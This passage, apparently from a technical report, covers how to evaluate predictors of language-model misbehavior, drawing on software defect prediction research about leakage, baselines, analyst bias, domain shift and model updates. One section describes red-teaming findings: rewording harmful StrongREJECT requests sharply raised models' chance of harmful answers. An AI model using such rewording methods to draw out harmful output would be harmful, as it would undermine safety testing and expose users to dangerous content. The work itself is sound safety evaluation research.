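For an AI model, the natural counterpart is the number of failing inputs found per response generated and graded. With Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking of the Qwen prompts, this rate was 2.7 per 1,000 responses, compared with about 1.1 when prompts were chosen at random.

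This number depends on both the forecaster and how the tester divides up the samples. Suppose a forecaster has identified many prompts that each have a 2% chance of failing, and the tester can sample at most 150 responses.

| Prompts tried | Responses per prompt | Failing prompts found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 1 | 3.0 |

With the same forecaster and budget, spreading the samples over more prompts finds three times as many failing prompts, but the tester learns very little about how often each prompt fails. Two forecasters can be compared by the number of failing prompts found only if the testers used the same number of responses per prompt and the same rule about whether to stop after the first failure.

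A model may write a hundred words in reply to one prompt and work for an hour on another, so tokens generated or money spent can be a better unit than samples. Human time may matter more than either. Herzig and colleagues needed four minutes per item to review bug reports. At that rate, reviewing the 10,089 flagged inputs would take 673 hours, or about seven and a half hours per failure found. Without the forecaster, finding each failure would take about 667 hours.

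### The minimum to report

Gray and colleagues ask researchers to report at least precision and recall, along with the size of the data set and its share of defects. Yao and Shepperd want researchers to publish all four counts so that readers can calculate F1, MCC or any other measure based on a single threshold. An evaluation of a misbehavior predictor should also report how accurate its probabilities are and how much effort it saves. For the running example, a short report could contain the following.

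| Item | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, how the developer chose them, and responses per input | 1,000,000 from ordinary use, one response each |
| Base rate in the test, and expected in use | 0.01% in both |
| Flagged failures, false alarms, missed failures, unflagged safe inputs | 90; 9,999; 10; 989,901 |
| Recall, with 95% confidence interval | 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Precision at the base rate expected in use | 0.9% |
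| AUROC and the precision-recall curve | about 0.995, plus the curve |
| Failures predicted and observed | 100 and 100 |
| Log loss compared with a constant forecast | 37% lower |
| Failures per 1,000 samples, flagged and random inputs | 8.9 and 0.1 |

Each result should stand next to the same result for a simple rule, such as flagging the longest prompts.

Few developers can grade a million ordinary responses, and a test with 10,000 would contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate recall. Developers can grade fewer responses by measuring recall on a collection of known failures and the false-positive rate on ordinary inputs, then using the odds formula to combine these with an estimate of the base rate and calculate precision. The result is only as accurate as the base-rate estimate, and it assumes that the known failures are as easy to recognize as those users will encounter.

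## Ruling out leaked data, weak baselines and selective analysis

A forecaster can do well on every measure in such a report and still be of little use, for example because its training data included near copies of the test prompts or because a much simpler rule does just as well. Defect prediction researchers made these mistakes for years, and some later measured how much the mistakes had inflated their results.

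### Copies in the test data

Keeping the test examples out of training does little to prevent leakage if the test set contains copies of the training examples, because some methods memorize them. NASA's defect data contain many copies, because each record describes a module by at most about 40 measurements, and different modules can have identical measurements.

Gray (2012), in *Software Defect Prediction Using Static Code Metrics*, counted the test records that also appeared in the training data. He divided each data set at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, as earlier researchers had done, and repeated this with 10,000 different divisions. On average, 91% of the test records in PC5 were also in the training data, compared with 84% in MC1 and 82% in PC2, the data set with the lowest base rate in the dispute over precision.

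To find out how much this could matter, Gray created 1,000 records of random numbers and labeled half of them defective. The numbers had no relation to the labels, and a random forest was right 47.8% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. He then added a second copy of some records and ran the test again.

| Records copied | Test records with a copy in training | Accuracy expected from memorizing | Accuracy measured |
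|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 48% | 47.8% |
| 25% | 36% | 67% | 67.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 79% | 80.2% |
| 75% | 77% | 88% | 88.4% |
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 95.0% |

The third column assumes that the forest is right about every record with a copy in the training data and still guesses on the rest. If a share $s$ of the test records has such a copy, and accuracy on new records is $a$, the measured accuracy is

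$$s+(1-s)\,a.$$

This matches Gray's results to within about a percentage point, so memorization explains nearly all of the improvement. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that cannot memorize individual records, improved much less. Copies can therefore change which method looks best, and Gray suspects that they contributed to random forests' good record on NASA data.

Gray, Bowes and colleagues (2011), in *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets*, concluded that most experiments on these data may have led to wrong findings. Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2012), in *Data Quality*, agreed only in part about the repeated records, since two modules can really have the same measurements. If that will also happen in a company's next release, a predictor deserves credit for recognizing the second module. They consider copies misleading mainly when the aim is to generalize to other software.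 In his thesis, Gray dealt with the problem by reporting results on repeated and new records separately, and pointed out that a lookup table could handle the repeated ones without any model.

The problem also occurs outside defect prediction. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) found that duplicated code sometimes inflated performance figures by as much as 100%. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined four data sets for training models to spot security flaws. In one, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions. In another, 3.3% were still copies after its creators had removed duplicates, because they had treated functions that differed only in spacing as different.

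Ding and colleagues then built a cleaner data set, PrimeVul. StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% when they trained and tested it on an older data set, BigVul. The same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul, and retraining it on PrimeVul raised this only to 18.05%.

Exact copies explain only part of that collapse. They made up 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions, so memorizing them could add at most 12.7 percentage points to recall. Also, only about a quarter of the functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul really were. Only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, which makes a high F1 harder to reach.

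### Paraphrases on both sides of the split

Prompts seldom repeat word for word, but safety benchmarks contain many paraphrases. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark in *AIR-Bench 2024* from 5 to 10 base prompts for each of 314 risk categories. They used GPT-4o to reword the base prompts, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority, while keeping the meaning. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, which is three times 1,898 and suggests two rewordings per base prompt. If so, and a developer split the prompts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, 96% of test prompts would have another version of the same request in the training data.

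Repeated responses cause the same problem more directly. If a developer grades five responses per prompt, each prompt produces five rows with identical features. If the developer then splits the data by row instead of by prompt, nearly every test row will have the same features as a training row, and often the same label.

Grouping the prompts by AIRBench's 314 intents, as Broadwater and Broadwater did, prevents both problems. They applied the same restriction to their nearest-neighbor rules. But related intents could still be split between the training and test sets. AIRBench has separate categories for hate speech about age, gender and occupation, so a forecaster might be trained on two of these and tested on the third.

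Gray's experiment with random data suggests a way to check a split. The developer gives each base request a random label, copies that label to all its versions and responses, and retrains the forecaster. The forecaster can then learn only which prompts are versions of the same request. The test AUROC should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher figure means the split has leaked.

Prompts from one collection can also resemble each other in ways unrelated to their content. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One, trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a data set absent from training. This means that the share of pairs in which it ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Removing paraphrases would not prevent this, because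 the classifier can still learn features specific to each collection.

### Training on the future

A random split of software data also puts older and newer code in both the training and test sets. Ding and colleagues point out that a function's repaired version can end up in the training data while its older, vulnerable version is in the test set. Programmers often fix the same flaw in several functions at once, and a random split can divide these fixes between the two sets. Tan and colleagues had objected to ordinary cross-validation for code changes in *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data* (2015) because it uses later changes to predict earlier ones.

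To prevent data leakage, PrimeVul sorts functions by the date of the code change. It uses the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and keeps functions from the same change in the same set.

Predictors that look up past examples also need to keep test data out of their libraries. *VulInstruct* (2025) gives a language model a library of past vulnerabilities, limited to cases disclosed before PrimeVul's test period. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026), a comparison of such systems, built its library from PrimeVul's training portion. Even with these precautions, the language model itself may already have been trained on the test functions, because they come from public projects.

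If a defect lies dormant, the code's "defective" label may also depend on a bug report that arrived after the prediction date, so a realistic test would train the predictor on the labels available on that date.

The risk of leakage is greatest in prompt collections that testers have built up over months. When a prompt makes the model misbehave, testers usually write variations on it. With a random split, the forecaster would train on the variations and then get credit for predicting the original discovery. To avoid this, the developer should choose a cutoff date, train only on prompts, responses and grades from before it, and test on prompts written later. The cutoff also applies to any features taken from tests of other models.

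### Repeating the last answer

Defect prediction studies usually keep the training data older than the test data by training on one release and testing on the next, but this again puts copies of the same records in both sets. Sun and colleagues found identical records in every pair of releases they compared from the same project. Most files survive from one release to the next, and most keep their label.

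*From Illusion to Insight* (Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues, 2025) compared trained predictors with a simple rule on six open-source Java projects. The rule gives each file the label it had in the previous release and calls every new file clean.

| Project | F1, repeating labels | F1, random forest | AUROC, repeating labels | AUROC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucene | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.793 | 0.888 |
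| Groovy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.668 | 0.812 |
| Derby | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.799 | 0.869 |
| Camel | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.567 | 0.795 |
| HBase | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.605 | 0.710 |
| JRuby | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.728 | 0.847 |

F1 here is the average of the F1 for defective files and the F1 for clean files, so labelling every file clean still scores 0.48 on Lucene. The random forest never beat the repeated labels on F1. SDPERL, a more elaborate system, beat them on one of five projects.

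The random forest had a higher AUROC than the rule on all six projects, so Hesamolhokama and colleagues go too far when they call the field's reported progress an illusion. Part of the forest's advantage is that the rule gives only two scores and cannot rank files with the same old label. A fairer baseline would rank files by their number of past bugs.

The trained predictors did worst on the files that matter most, those whose label changed. On Lucene, the random forest's F1 was 0.90 for edited files that kept their label and 0.24 for those whose label changed. A second predictor, a linear support vector machine, predicted the same label for the old and new versions of all 91 Lucene files whose label had changed. It therefore labelled 53 of the new versions correctly only because it had mislabelled the old ones.

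Hesamolhokama and colleagues propose a system in which several language models debate each code change. On Lucene, it caught 52% of the 25 newly defective files, while the random forest caught none once the researchers excluded such lucky errors. But the debate system also wrongly flagged 29% of the roughly 860 edited files that had been clean and stayed clean, so it would raise about 250 false alarms to find 13 defective files.

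Using earlier results as the forecast would have worked just as well on AIRBench, where all but seven of the 771 prompts that made Qwen fail in the short run did so again in the long one. A rule that flags every prompt with an earlier failure would have a precision of 99% and a lift of 3.6, higher than the trained forecaster's 2.54. Broadwater and Broadwater avoided this problem by ranking only prompts with no earlier failure. A developer who reuses test prompts on a new version of a model should take a similar precaution and report separately on the prompts whose result changed.

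### Simple rules

Some complicated predictors perform worse than rules that take a few minutes to write. DeepJIT and CC2Vec are neural networks that read a code change and predict whether it introduces a bug. In *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021), Zhengran Zeng and colleagues compared them with a logistic regression whose only input was the number of lines the change added. The simple model outperformed both networks on a data set of more than 310,000 changes.

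Besides the rules based on prompt length and similar past prompts, a forecaster of misbehavior should have to beat a baseline that predicts the average failure rate of the prompt's topic. Failure rates vary widely between topics, so a forecaster could get good results just by recognizing the topic. When Zeng and colleagues ran AIRBench on 22 models, the models refused hate speech most consistently and were less likely to refuse requests for medical, legal or financial advice.

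Suppose a test has 500 prompts about hate speech, 10 of which fail, and 500 about legal advice, 150 of which fail. A forecaster that gives every legal prompt the same high score and every hate speech prompt the same low score has an AUROC of 0.76, even though its scores can't be used to tell which legal prompts will fail.

A test within topics exposes this. The developer compares each failing prompt only with safe prompts on the same topic. If topic $t$ has $f_t$ failing and $s_t$ safe prompts, and the AUROC among them is $A_t$, the combined figure is

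$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,s_t\,A_t}{\sum_t f_t\,s_t}.$$

In the example this is exactly 0.5. The developer can also shuffle the scores among the prompts within each topic and recalculate lift. Any lift that remains comes from the topic.

The AIRBench results leave open how much of the forecaster's success was of this kind. An XGBoost model that used only the benchmark's own labels, such as risk category, had a lift of 1.25 for Qwen and 1.50 for Gemma, well below the main forecaster's. But for Qwen, a model that used only six features of each prompt's cluster of similar prompts, such as the cluster's size and density, had a lift of 2.30. These features nearly identify the cluster, so much of the lift for Qwen could come from recognizing broad subject matter. For Gemma, a model using the same features had a lift of 0.84, which is worse than chance.

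PrimeVul includes a stricter version of the test, which pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. The two are at least 80% identical, so recognizing the general kind of code doesn't help to tell them apart. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 labeled both functions the same in 544 of 564 pairs. Of the other 20 pairs, it labeled 13 correctly and reversed 7, a split that could easily occur by chance. StarCoder2 had seemed far better on BigVul's pairs, where it labeled 35% correctly and reversed 2%.

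AIRBench's rewordings could supply similar pairs of prompts. The developer would look for requests where the model fails much more often with one wording than with another, and count how often the forecaster gives the riskier wording the higher score. Five responses per prompt are too few for this, because a difference of one failure in five against none is usually luck. With 150 responses per prompt, a difference of 30 failures against 3 is too large to put down to luck.

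A forecaster that fails these tests may still help decide which topics need more testing, but so would a short table of failure rates by topic. An operator could not use either to decide which legal questions to hold back.

### How much depends on the analyst

Researchers also make choices that readers seldom see, such as how to clean the data, which settings to try and which results to publish. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall tried to measure the combined effect of these choices in *Researcher Bias* (2014). They gathered 600 results from 42 defect prediction studies, converted them to a common measure of accuracy, and estimated how much of the variation each factor explained. The research group that did the work explained 31% of the variation, compared with 1.3% for the choice of algorithm.

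Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues replied in 2016 that research groups tend to stick to the same data sets and the same kinds of code measurement. If one group always works on easy data and another on hard data, the effect of the data will look like a difference between the groups. When they reanalyzed the results to reduce this overlap, the research group mattered less than the kind of measurement. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes answered that the reanalysis covered only 21% of their original results. They found that the group still mattered more than the algorithm on a larger subset.

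Past studies cannot fully settle whether the research group affects the results, because too few groups worked on the same data. Settling it would require several groups to analyze the same data independently. Any effect they found would not necessarily be due to bias in the ordinary sense, since groups also differ in skill and routine habits.

Shepperd, Song and colleagues documented some of those habits. They looked at five articles on NASA's data in a leading journal, and had to ask the authors which of two versions each had used. None of the four articles that reported experiments mentioned dealing with duplicates. Such details can matter. Both versions of the PC2 dataset describe 5,589 modules, but Shepperd and colleagues counted 984 identical records in one and 4,621 in the other, probably because the second has fewer measurements to distinguish modules.

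Reporting the best of many methods inflates results even when each test is sound. Hesamolhokama and colleagues tried 52 ways of assigning language models to the roles in their debate and chose one by its results on Lucene. The chosen system caught 52% of newly defective files in Lucene but 29% to 50% in the other five projects. The projects differ in other ways, so selection may not account for the whole gap.

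Broadwater and Broadwater compared 17 ranking methods, and their records do not show that they chose their main method before seeing the results of the long run. Choosing it afterwards could have exaggerated its lift. As a rough calculation, suppose ten methods are equally good and each finds 37 of Gemma's hidden failures on average. Chance would typically move each count by about six, so the best of the ten would find about 46 if their errors were independent. Its lift would appear to be 2.15 instead of 1.73. The real inflation would be smaller, because the methods ranked the same prompts and often agreed. Broadwater and Broadwater published the results of all 17 methods, so readers can judge the effect of the choice for themselves.

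Shepperd, Bowes and Hall recommended blind analysis, in which the analysts do not know which results belong to which method until they have finished. Holding back part of the data is simpler when testing a forecaster. With AIRBench, a developer could choose the features, settings and accuracy measure using 250 of the 314 intents, and write those choices down. A colleague who had withheld the long-run results for the other 64 intents would then score the finished forecaster on them once.

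## Testing on kinds of input the predictor has not seen

The 64 withheld intents would still come from AIRBench, so the same people chose them, the same model reworded the prompts and the same grader judged the responses. A forecaster that does well on them may still fail on coding tasks or with a new type of customer. A developer launching a new product also has no graded responses from its users to train on. Software teams face the same problem with new projects, which have no record of past bugs. They address it with cross-project prediction, training a predictor on some projects and using it on another.

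### From one software project to another

In *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009), Zimmermann and four colleagues trained a predictor of software defects on one data set and tested it on another, for 622 pairs in all. The 28 data sets came from 12 systems, including the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer, parts of Windows and several open-source projects. The features described code changes, complexity and bugs found before release, mostly relative to the amount of code. The researchers counted a pair as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 75%. Only 21 pairs (3.4%) succeeded.

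A predictor trained on one project did not reliably find defects in a similar one. A predictor trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective components in Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%. One trained on Internet Explorer found 4% of those in Firefox, with a precision of 54%. Across all the pairs of projects, accuracy was higher when both came from the same domain, but there was no significant difference in precision or recall.

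The threshold of 75% on every measure was high. Zimmermann lists six predictors from an earlier study as evidence that prediction within a project works fairly well, and four of those would have fallen below it on precision, recall or both. The 622 pairs overlap heavily because they come from only 12 systems, so 3.4% is a rough figure.

Turhan, Menzies and colleagues used ten projects to compare defect predictors trained on a company's own data with predictors trained on data from other companies. The outside data raised recall but also produced more false alarms. The researchers then found the outside modules most similar to each module in the new project and trained only on those. This helped, and it did not require knowing which modules in the new project were defective.

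Many more elaborate methods followed, and a 2017 benchmark compared 24 of them. Soon after it appeared, a reader noticed that one method ranked below another despite better average results. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"*, explain that they had ranked the methods using the wrong output of a statistics package. In the corrected ranking, only six methods beat pooling all the data from other projects, and seventeen did worse. Prediction within a project moved from the middle of the ranking to a close second.

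The method that ranked first takes the logarithm of each measurement and shifts the training data so that its median matches the new project's. Suppose the median file has 100 lines in the old project and 400 in the new one. The method treats a 200-line file from the old project like an 800-line file from the new one, because both are twice the median length for their project.

### Good rankings with bad thresholds

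*Recalling the "imprecision" of cross-project defect prediction* (Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu, 2012) disputed the pessimistic verdict. Because teams have limited time to inspect files, it compared predictors by how many bugs a team would find for a fixed amount of inspection. By this standard, cross-project predictors did about as well as local ones.

An invented example shows how both verdicts can be right. A project has 100 files, 20 of them defective. A local predictor scores 20 files above 50%, and 16 of these are defective, so its precision and recall are both 80%. A predictor from another project ranks the files in the same order but scores them all lower. Only four files, all defective, score above 50%, so its recall is 20% and it fails the 2009 test. But a team that inspects the 20 highest-scored files finds 16 defective ones with either predictor.

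Something like this may have happened with the predictor trained on Internet Explorer. Its recall on Firefox was 4% and its precision was 54%, so it flagged only about seven components for every 100 that were defective. The threshold was therefore much too strict for Firefox, but these figures don't measure how well the predictor ranked the components that fell below it.

The corrected benchmark contains more evidence that ranking and thresholds are separate problems. The table gives results for two of its data collections, AEEEM and NETGENE. Unlike AUROC, the G-measure depends on the threshold, because it is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of clean files that the predictor leaves unflagged.

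| Training data | AEEEM, AUROC | AEEEM, G-measure | NETGENE, AUROC | NETGENE, G-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other projects, unchanged | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| All other projects, medians matched | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Similar modules from other projects | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Same project, cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

On AEEEM, selecting similar modules left AUROC at 0.72 but raised the G-measure from 0.52 to 0.62. It changed which files crossed the threshold but did not improve the overall ranking. The local predictor had the best ranking and the lowest G-measure, probably because it flagged too few files.

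The NETGENE results support the pessimists, with an AUROC of 0.86 for the local predictor and 0.68 for the best cross-project method in the table. Changing the threshold cannot close that gap. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since cross-validation trains the local predictor on other files from the same release. Herbold left cross-validation out of his later benchmark because it overestimates how well local predictors would do in practice.

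Cost also limits what we can conclude from the argument by Rahman and colleagues, because almost none of the methods in Herbold's later benchmark did significantly better than flagging every file. Herbold did not test local predictors, so cross-project predictors may still be just as good as local ones, but that would matter little if neither kind saved money. Tunkel (2021) argues that researchers must measure cost savings directly to make reasonable claims about the economic benefits of defect prediction.

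The difference between ranking inputs by risk and applying a risk threshold matters most when a developer moves from testing a model to operating it. A tester who can check 500 prompts from a new domain needs only a good ranking. An operator who refuses every request with a predicted risk above 10% also needs accurate probabilities, and in a new domain these are more likely than the ranking to become unreliable.

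### What can change in a new domain

Sharma and Sadam (2022), in *How Far Does the Predictive Decision Impact the Software Project?*, attribute most failures of cross-project prediction to differences between the old and new projects' data. The data can differ in the features of the inputs, the base rate of failure, or the relation between features and failure, and each difference requires a different repair.

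Suppose only the features change. Users of the new product might send more medical questions, while each kind of question remains exactly as risky as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The developer can correct for it by giving each training example $x$ the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

so that examples common in the new domain count for more. Importance sampling uses the same kind of ratio, but for responses instead of inputs. To estimate the weights, the developer can train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an input a probability $c$ of being new, the weight is $c/(1-c)$. None of this requires grading any responses in the new domain.

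Reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If medical questions made up 1% of 5,000 training prompts and will make up 50% of the new traffic, each of the 50 medical prompts gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 198, so the weighted data are about as informative as 198 equally weighted prompts. Reweighting cannot help if the training data contain no medical questions.

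The base rate can also change on its own. Failing prompts still look like the old failing prompts, and safe ones like the old safe ones, but failures are more or less common. The ranking then remains as good as before, and the developer only has to adjust the probabilities:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})},$$

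where $\pi$ is the base rate in each domain. A forecaster trained where 20% of responses failed and used where 2% fail has to multiply its odds by about 0.08, which turns a forecast of 50% into one of 7.5%. The correction for rebalanced training data works the same way, except that there the developer changed the base rate on purpose.

The developer can estimate the new base rate by grading a random sample of responses. It takes less work to count how many new inputs the forecaster flags and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the recall and false-positive rate measured in the old domain. As with graders, a small error in the false-positive rate can make the estimate very inaccurate when failures are rare.

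The hardest change to repair is in the relation between features and failure, often called concept shift. In medical questions, a user's claim to be a pharmacist might make harmful help more likely. In a coding task, the same claim might make no difference, and the risk of cheating might depend on whether an honest program can pass the tests. Reweighting cannot correct for this, and ungraded inputs cannot show that the relation has changed, so the developer needs graded responses from the new domain. If riskier inputs still get higher scores, the developer only needs to fit a new curve from scores to probabilities, for example by Platt scaling. Otherwise, the developer has to retrain the forecaster, perhaps with different features.

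Defect prediction researchers have tried to handle these problems automatically. Sharma and Sadam describe three methods. One gives more weight to some training records, another looks for a set of features on which the two projects resemble each other, and the third also allows for differences in how features relate to defects. The weighting method came within 10% of the best score in the corrected benchmark. The method that looks for common features depends heavily on which old project supplies the data, so other researchers added a step that chooses the projects first.

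In practice several things change at once, but a graded sample from the new domain can help separate them. If AUROC stays about the same but the predicted number of failures is wrong, the probabilities need adjusting. If AUROC drops, the developer can recalculate it on the old test data, weighted to resemble the new inputs. A similar drop in the weighted AUROC would suggest that the new mix of inputs is harder to rank. If the weighted AUROC stays high, the relation between features and failure has probably changed.

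The sample has to contain enough failures. If 1% of responses are failures, finding about 50 takes 5,000 graded responses, which is as much work as building some forecasters.

### Probes on unfamiliar data sets

Ashok and May trained probes to predict which answer Llama 3.1 8B would give to multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification tasks after writing out its reasoning. If a probe was confident enough, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning. To test whether the probes worked on data sets absent from training, the researchers held out each data set in turn and trained and calibrated a probe on all the others.

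On unfamiliar data sets, the system cut the computation needed to generate answers by 81% on average and lost 2.3% in accuracy. With training data from the same data set, it cut computation by 65% and accuracy rose by 0.46%. These averages cover different collections of data sets, so they are not strictly comparable. But savings rise when the probes answer more often, so the larger savings and lower accuracy on unfamiliar data may mean the probes were overconfident there. The conformal guarantee does not apply to unfamiliar data.

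The loss of accuracy also understates how often the probes mispredicted the model. Probes tended to be wrong on questions that the model itself would have got wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. When forecasting misbehavior, every wrong prediction counts as an error. The unfamiliar data were also fairly similar to the training data, because a probe tested on one set of multiple-choice questions had trained on others. Whether middle or late layers gave the best predictions depended on the data set, which suggests that larger changes in the data could cause trouble, since a layer chosen in one domain may be a poor choice in the next.

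Results on a harder test varied widely between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether each of three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B) would answer a factual question correctly. The questions came from two existing collections, PopQA and TriviaQA, and a new one, ConfabQA, which includes obscure facts and events too recent for the models to know about. Kazei trained a probe on each collection and tested it on the other two without adjusting it.

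A probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome in the test data. For Llama, the margin averaged 18.9 percentage points within a collection and 15.2 points on a new one, so the probe kept about 81% of its advantage. It beat the baseline in five of the six transfers. For Gemma and Qwen, the probes were on average less accurate than the baseline on new collections, with margins that were −54% and −14% of those within a collection.

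A probe can fail on new kinds of input because it has learned a shortcut. In ConfabQA, Qwen answered 47.3% of the questions about older facts correctly but 19.5% of those about recent facts, and nearly every recent question mentions a year. A probe can therefore do fairly well by recognizing recent years, which may not help with questions from another collection. Simple features of the question text were enough to separate recent questions from older ones about 95% of the time. The Qwen probe's advantage on ConfabQA shrank to about 2.4 points when the probe was compared with predictors based on such features.

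Kazei suggests that the probe on Llama transfers better to new kinds of input because of how Meta trained the model. One stage of that training taught Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Model size does not seem to explain the difference. On PopQA, the probe's advantage over text-based predictors was barely larger for Qwen3-4B than for Qwen3-1.7B, while its advantage for Llama was more than four times as large as for either. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the effect of changing only that training stage.

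The comparison is complicated because refusals counted as incorrect answers. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions and Qwen 1.7%, so part of what carried over may have been the ability to predict refusals. When Kazei excluded refusals in separate tests within PopQA and TriviaQA, the Llama probe kept about 83% of its advantage over text-based predictors.

The negative margins also measure accuracy at only one threshold, a weakness Rahman and colleagues complained about. Suppose a model answers only 15% of the questions in a new collection correctly. Always predicting "incorrect" is then right 85% of the time. A probe that recognizes 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the incorrect ones is right 80% of the time, so its margin is −5 points, even though its AUROC could be about 0.88. A new threshold might therefore fix some of the failed transfers, and computing AUROC would help show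 which ones.

Neither experiment tested misbehavior, and Kazei's models were very small. Still, the contrast between Llama and the others is a good reason not to assume that a probing method will work on new kinds of input just because it did for another model. A developer should hold out one whole domain at a time, such as all coding tasks or all medical questions, and choose the layer, features and threshold without it. The results for each domain matter more than the average, which can hide a domain where the forecaster fails. With five domains, there are only five tests of transfer, even if each domain contains thousands of prompts.

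### The same request in different words

A prompt can express a familiar request in unfamiliar words. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 new versions of each StrongREJECT request. The results resemble what different users might type if they wanted the same thing, because the researchers did not ask for versions designed to get past a model's safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biological threats, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate how likely each version was to produce a harmful answer.

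Rewording a request often changed the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated failure probability of about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. On the same request, Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.02% to 45%.

Estimates as small as one in eight million are hard to verify, but direct sampling confirmed that wording affects the risk of a harmful answer. For each of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

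| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

This comparison shows how much risk can vary between prompts that ask for nearly the same thing. It does not show that rewording usually makes a request riskier, because it compares one original with the worst of 25 alternatives. Some of the variation may come from small changes in meaning. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent to the originals, but in three of the ten example pairs they print, the new version drops or softens part of the request.

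These results limit how precisely anyone can forecast risk from meaning alone. Suppose a request has 25 wordings. The model fails once in 100,000 tries on 24 of them and a quarter of the time on the other. A forecaster that uses only the meaning must give all 25 the same score. Its best forecast is the average, 1%, which is perfectly calibrated if users choose among the wordings at random. But that forecast is 1,000 times too high for the 24 safer wordings and 25 times too low for the dangerous one.

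An operator deciding whether to answer a particular prompt therefore needs a forecaster that also uses the prompt's wording, either from the text or from the model's activations. Measurements of wording helped rank AIRBench prompts for Qwen but were nearly useless for Gemma, and that test mostly compared different requests rather than rewordings of the same request. The rewording experiment did not test whether any forecaster could pick out the riskiest version of a request.

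The results also suggest that testers can find more failures by spreading their samples across wordings. In the example with 25 wordings, sampling one ordinary wording 25 times has a 0.025% chance of producing a failure, while sampling each wording once has a 25% chance. A low failure rate on a single wording, even over thousands of responses, is therefore weak evidence that the request is safe in other wordings.

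Angell and colleagues then predicted risk on unseen prompts and reported that the predictions were reliable. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to predict how risky the worst prompts among the other 70% would be. Each request had 25 versions, so the chance that none of them fell in the 30% was about one in 7,500. Almost every "unseen" prompt was therefore a new wording of a request the researchers had already measured, so the result does not show whether the predictions hold for new requests.

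## Testing on the next version of the model

A forecaster can also go wrong when the developer replaces the model, even if the inputs stay the same. The failure probabilities were measured on the old version, which fewer and fewer people use, and the forecaster may have to score prompts for the new version before anyone has graded its responses.

### Better on average, worse on many inputs

A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version loses:

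$$\text{NFR}=P(\text{new version wrong}\mid\text{old version right}).$$

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured this rate in several families of open models. When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2, accuracy on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, rose from 33.3% to 41.5%. Their figures imply these counts:

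| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 725 | 274 | 999 |
| Old version wrong | 520 | 1,481 | 2,001 |
| Total | 1,245 | 1,755 | 3,000 |

The new version gained 520 correct answers and lost 274. Accuracy reflects only the net gain of 246 answers, or 8.2 percentage points. The negative flip rate was 274/999, or 27.4%.

Sheng and Lu studied five such updates, each between two models of the same family, both with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Besides MMLU-Pro, they used GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). Each version answered each question once without a separate reasoning phase, always choosing its most probable next token. The table shows the negative flip rates.

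| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
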